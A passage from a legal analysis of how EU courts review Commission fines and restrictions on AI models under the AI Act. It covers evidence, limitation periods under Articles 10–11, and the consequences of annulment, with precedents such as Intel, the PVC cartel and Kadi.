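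*Chalkor* gives a fined developer a strong argument against superficial court review of a model evaluation. But the Court held that the company must normally raise objections and support them with evidence, so the judges will not search hundreds of test results for an error. It is uncertain how far the judgment would reduce the Commission's freedom on complex technical questions. A court could apply it by closely examining whether the tests support the alleged infringement, while letting the Commission choose between respectable test methods.

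A fined developer can probably also use new evidence. Schrepel notes that companies in competition cases may present evidence to the General Court for the first time. The AI Act contains nothing like the stricter rule that stopped ByteDance from doing so. An expert report finished after the decision might therefore help the developer, although judges may give more weight to points the developer raised earlier.

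### Limitation periods

Article 10 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. The period starts on the day of the conduct, or on the day the conduct ends if it continues or recurs. If a developer keeps selling a model under an inadequate framework, the period may therefore not start until the developer corrects the fault.

Suppose the developer ends the conduct on 1 September 2027. The Commission initially has until 1 September 2032 to impose a fine. An information request in June 2030 starts a new five-year period, which runs until June 2035. Further requests can extend the deadline again, but normally not beyond 1 September 2037, ten years after the conduct ended.

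The limitation period also pauses while the EU courts review a Commission decision, and that time is added to the ten-year limit. If the Commission fined the developer in 2031 and the courts annulled the fine after three years of litigation, the final limit would move to September 2040. The wording is not restricted to cases about fines, so a developer might also pause the period by challenging an information request.

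These limits will seldom protect a developer, because five years is a long time in this industry and the Commission can restart the period with a letter. They also apply only to fines, so the Commission could still request measures for an old model that remained dangerous, however long ago the original fault occurred. Once a fine is final, Article 11 gives the Commission another five years to collect it, and each attempt to enforce payment restarts that period.

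### What annulment achieves

The law treats an annulled decision as if it had never existed. If the court annuls a request to withdraw a model, the developer may offer the model again. A fine for ignoring that request would also lose its basis, but the developer must challenge the fine separately and before the deadline. The Commission can appeal, but an appeal does not normally keep the annulled decision in force.

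Article 266 TFEU requires the Commission to take the measures necessary to comply with the judgment. The court does not tell the Commission what its new decision should be, and the reason for the annulment largely determines what the Commission can do next:

| Reason for the annulment | What the Commission can do next |
|---|---|
| It did not hear the developer properly | Hold a proper hearing and decide again |
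| It gave inadequate reasons | Adopt a new decision with a full explanation |
| It ignored a relevant factor in a model evaluation | Repeat the assessment and act if the result justifies it |
| It requested a disproportionate measure | Request a milder one |
| It had no power to act | Use another power, if one applies, or ask the legislature for a new one |

After a procedural fault, the Commission does not have to restart the whole case. In June 1994 the Court of Justice annulled a decision against a cartel of PVC producers because the Commission had not authenticated the document properly. The Commission adopted a new decision six weeks later, without a new hearing. In *Limburgse Vinyl Maatschappij* (2002), the Court accepted this because the fault had occurred only at the final stage and the earlier steps remained valid.

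The Commission can also try again after a more serious defeat. It fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the General Court annulled that fine in 2022, mainly because of errors in the economic analysis. In 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the part of the conduct on which its findings had not been overturned. The General Court reduced that fine to about €237 million in December 2025, 16 years after the original decision.

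A developer is more likely to avoid a second restriction than a second fine. A fine punishes past conduct, so the Commission can reuse old evidence if it is sound and the limitation period has not expired. A new restriction must address a present danger, so if the developer has replaced the model or added a filter during the case, the Commission would probably need a fresh evaluation before imposing one.

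Under Article 264 TFEU, the court can also keep an annulled decision in force temporarily, as the General Court did at the Commission's request in the dispute over TikTok's supervisory fee.

*Kadi* (2008) is a closer precedent for a safety measure. The Court of Justice annulled an EU regulation freezing the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of financing terrorism, because the EU had neither shown him the evidence against him nor given him a hearing. But the court kept the freeze in place for up to three months because he might otherwise have moved his money and the freeze might still have proved justified. If the Commission restricted a dangerous model without a proper hearing, a court could annul the restriction but leave it in force for a few weeks while the Commission heard the developer. The developer's best response would be evidence that an existing safeguard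 had removed the danger.
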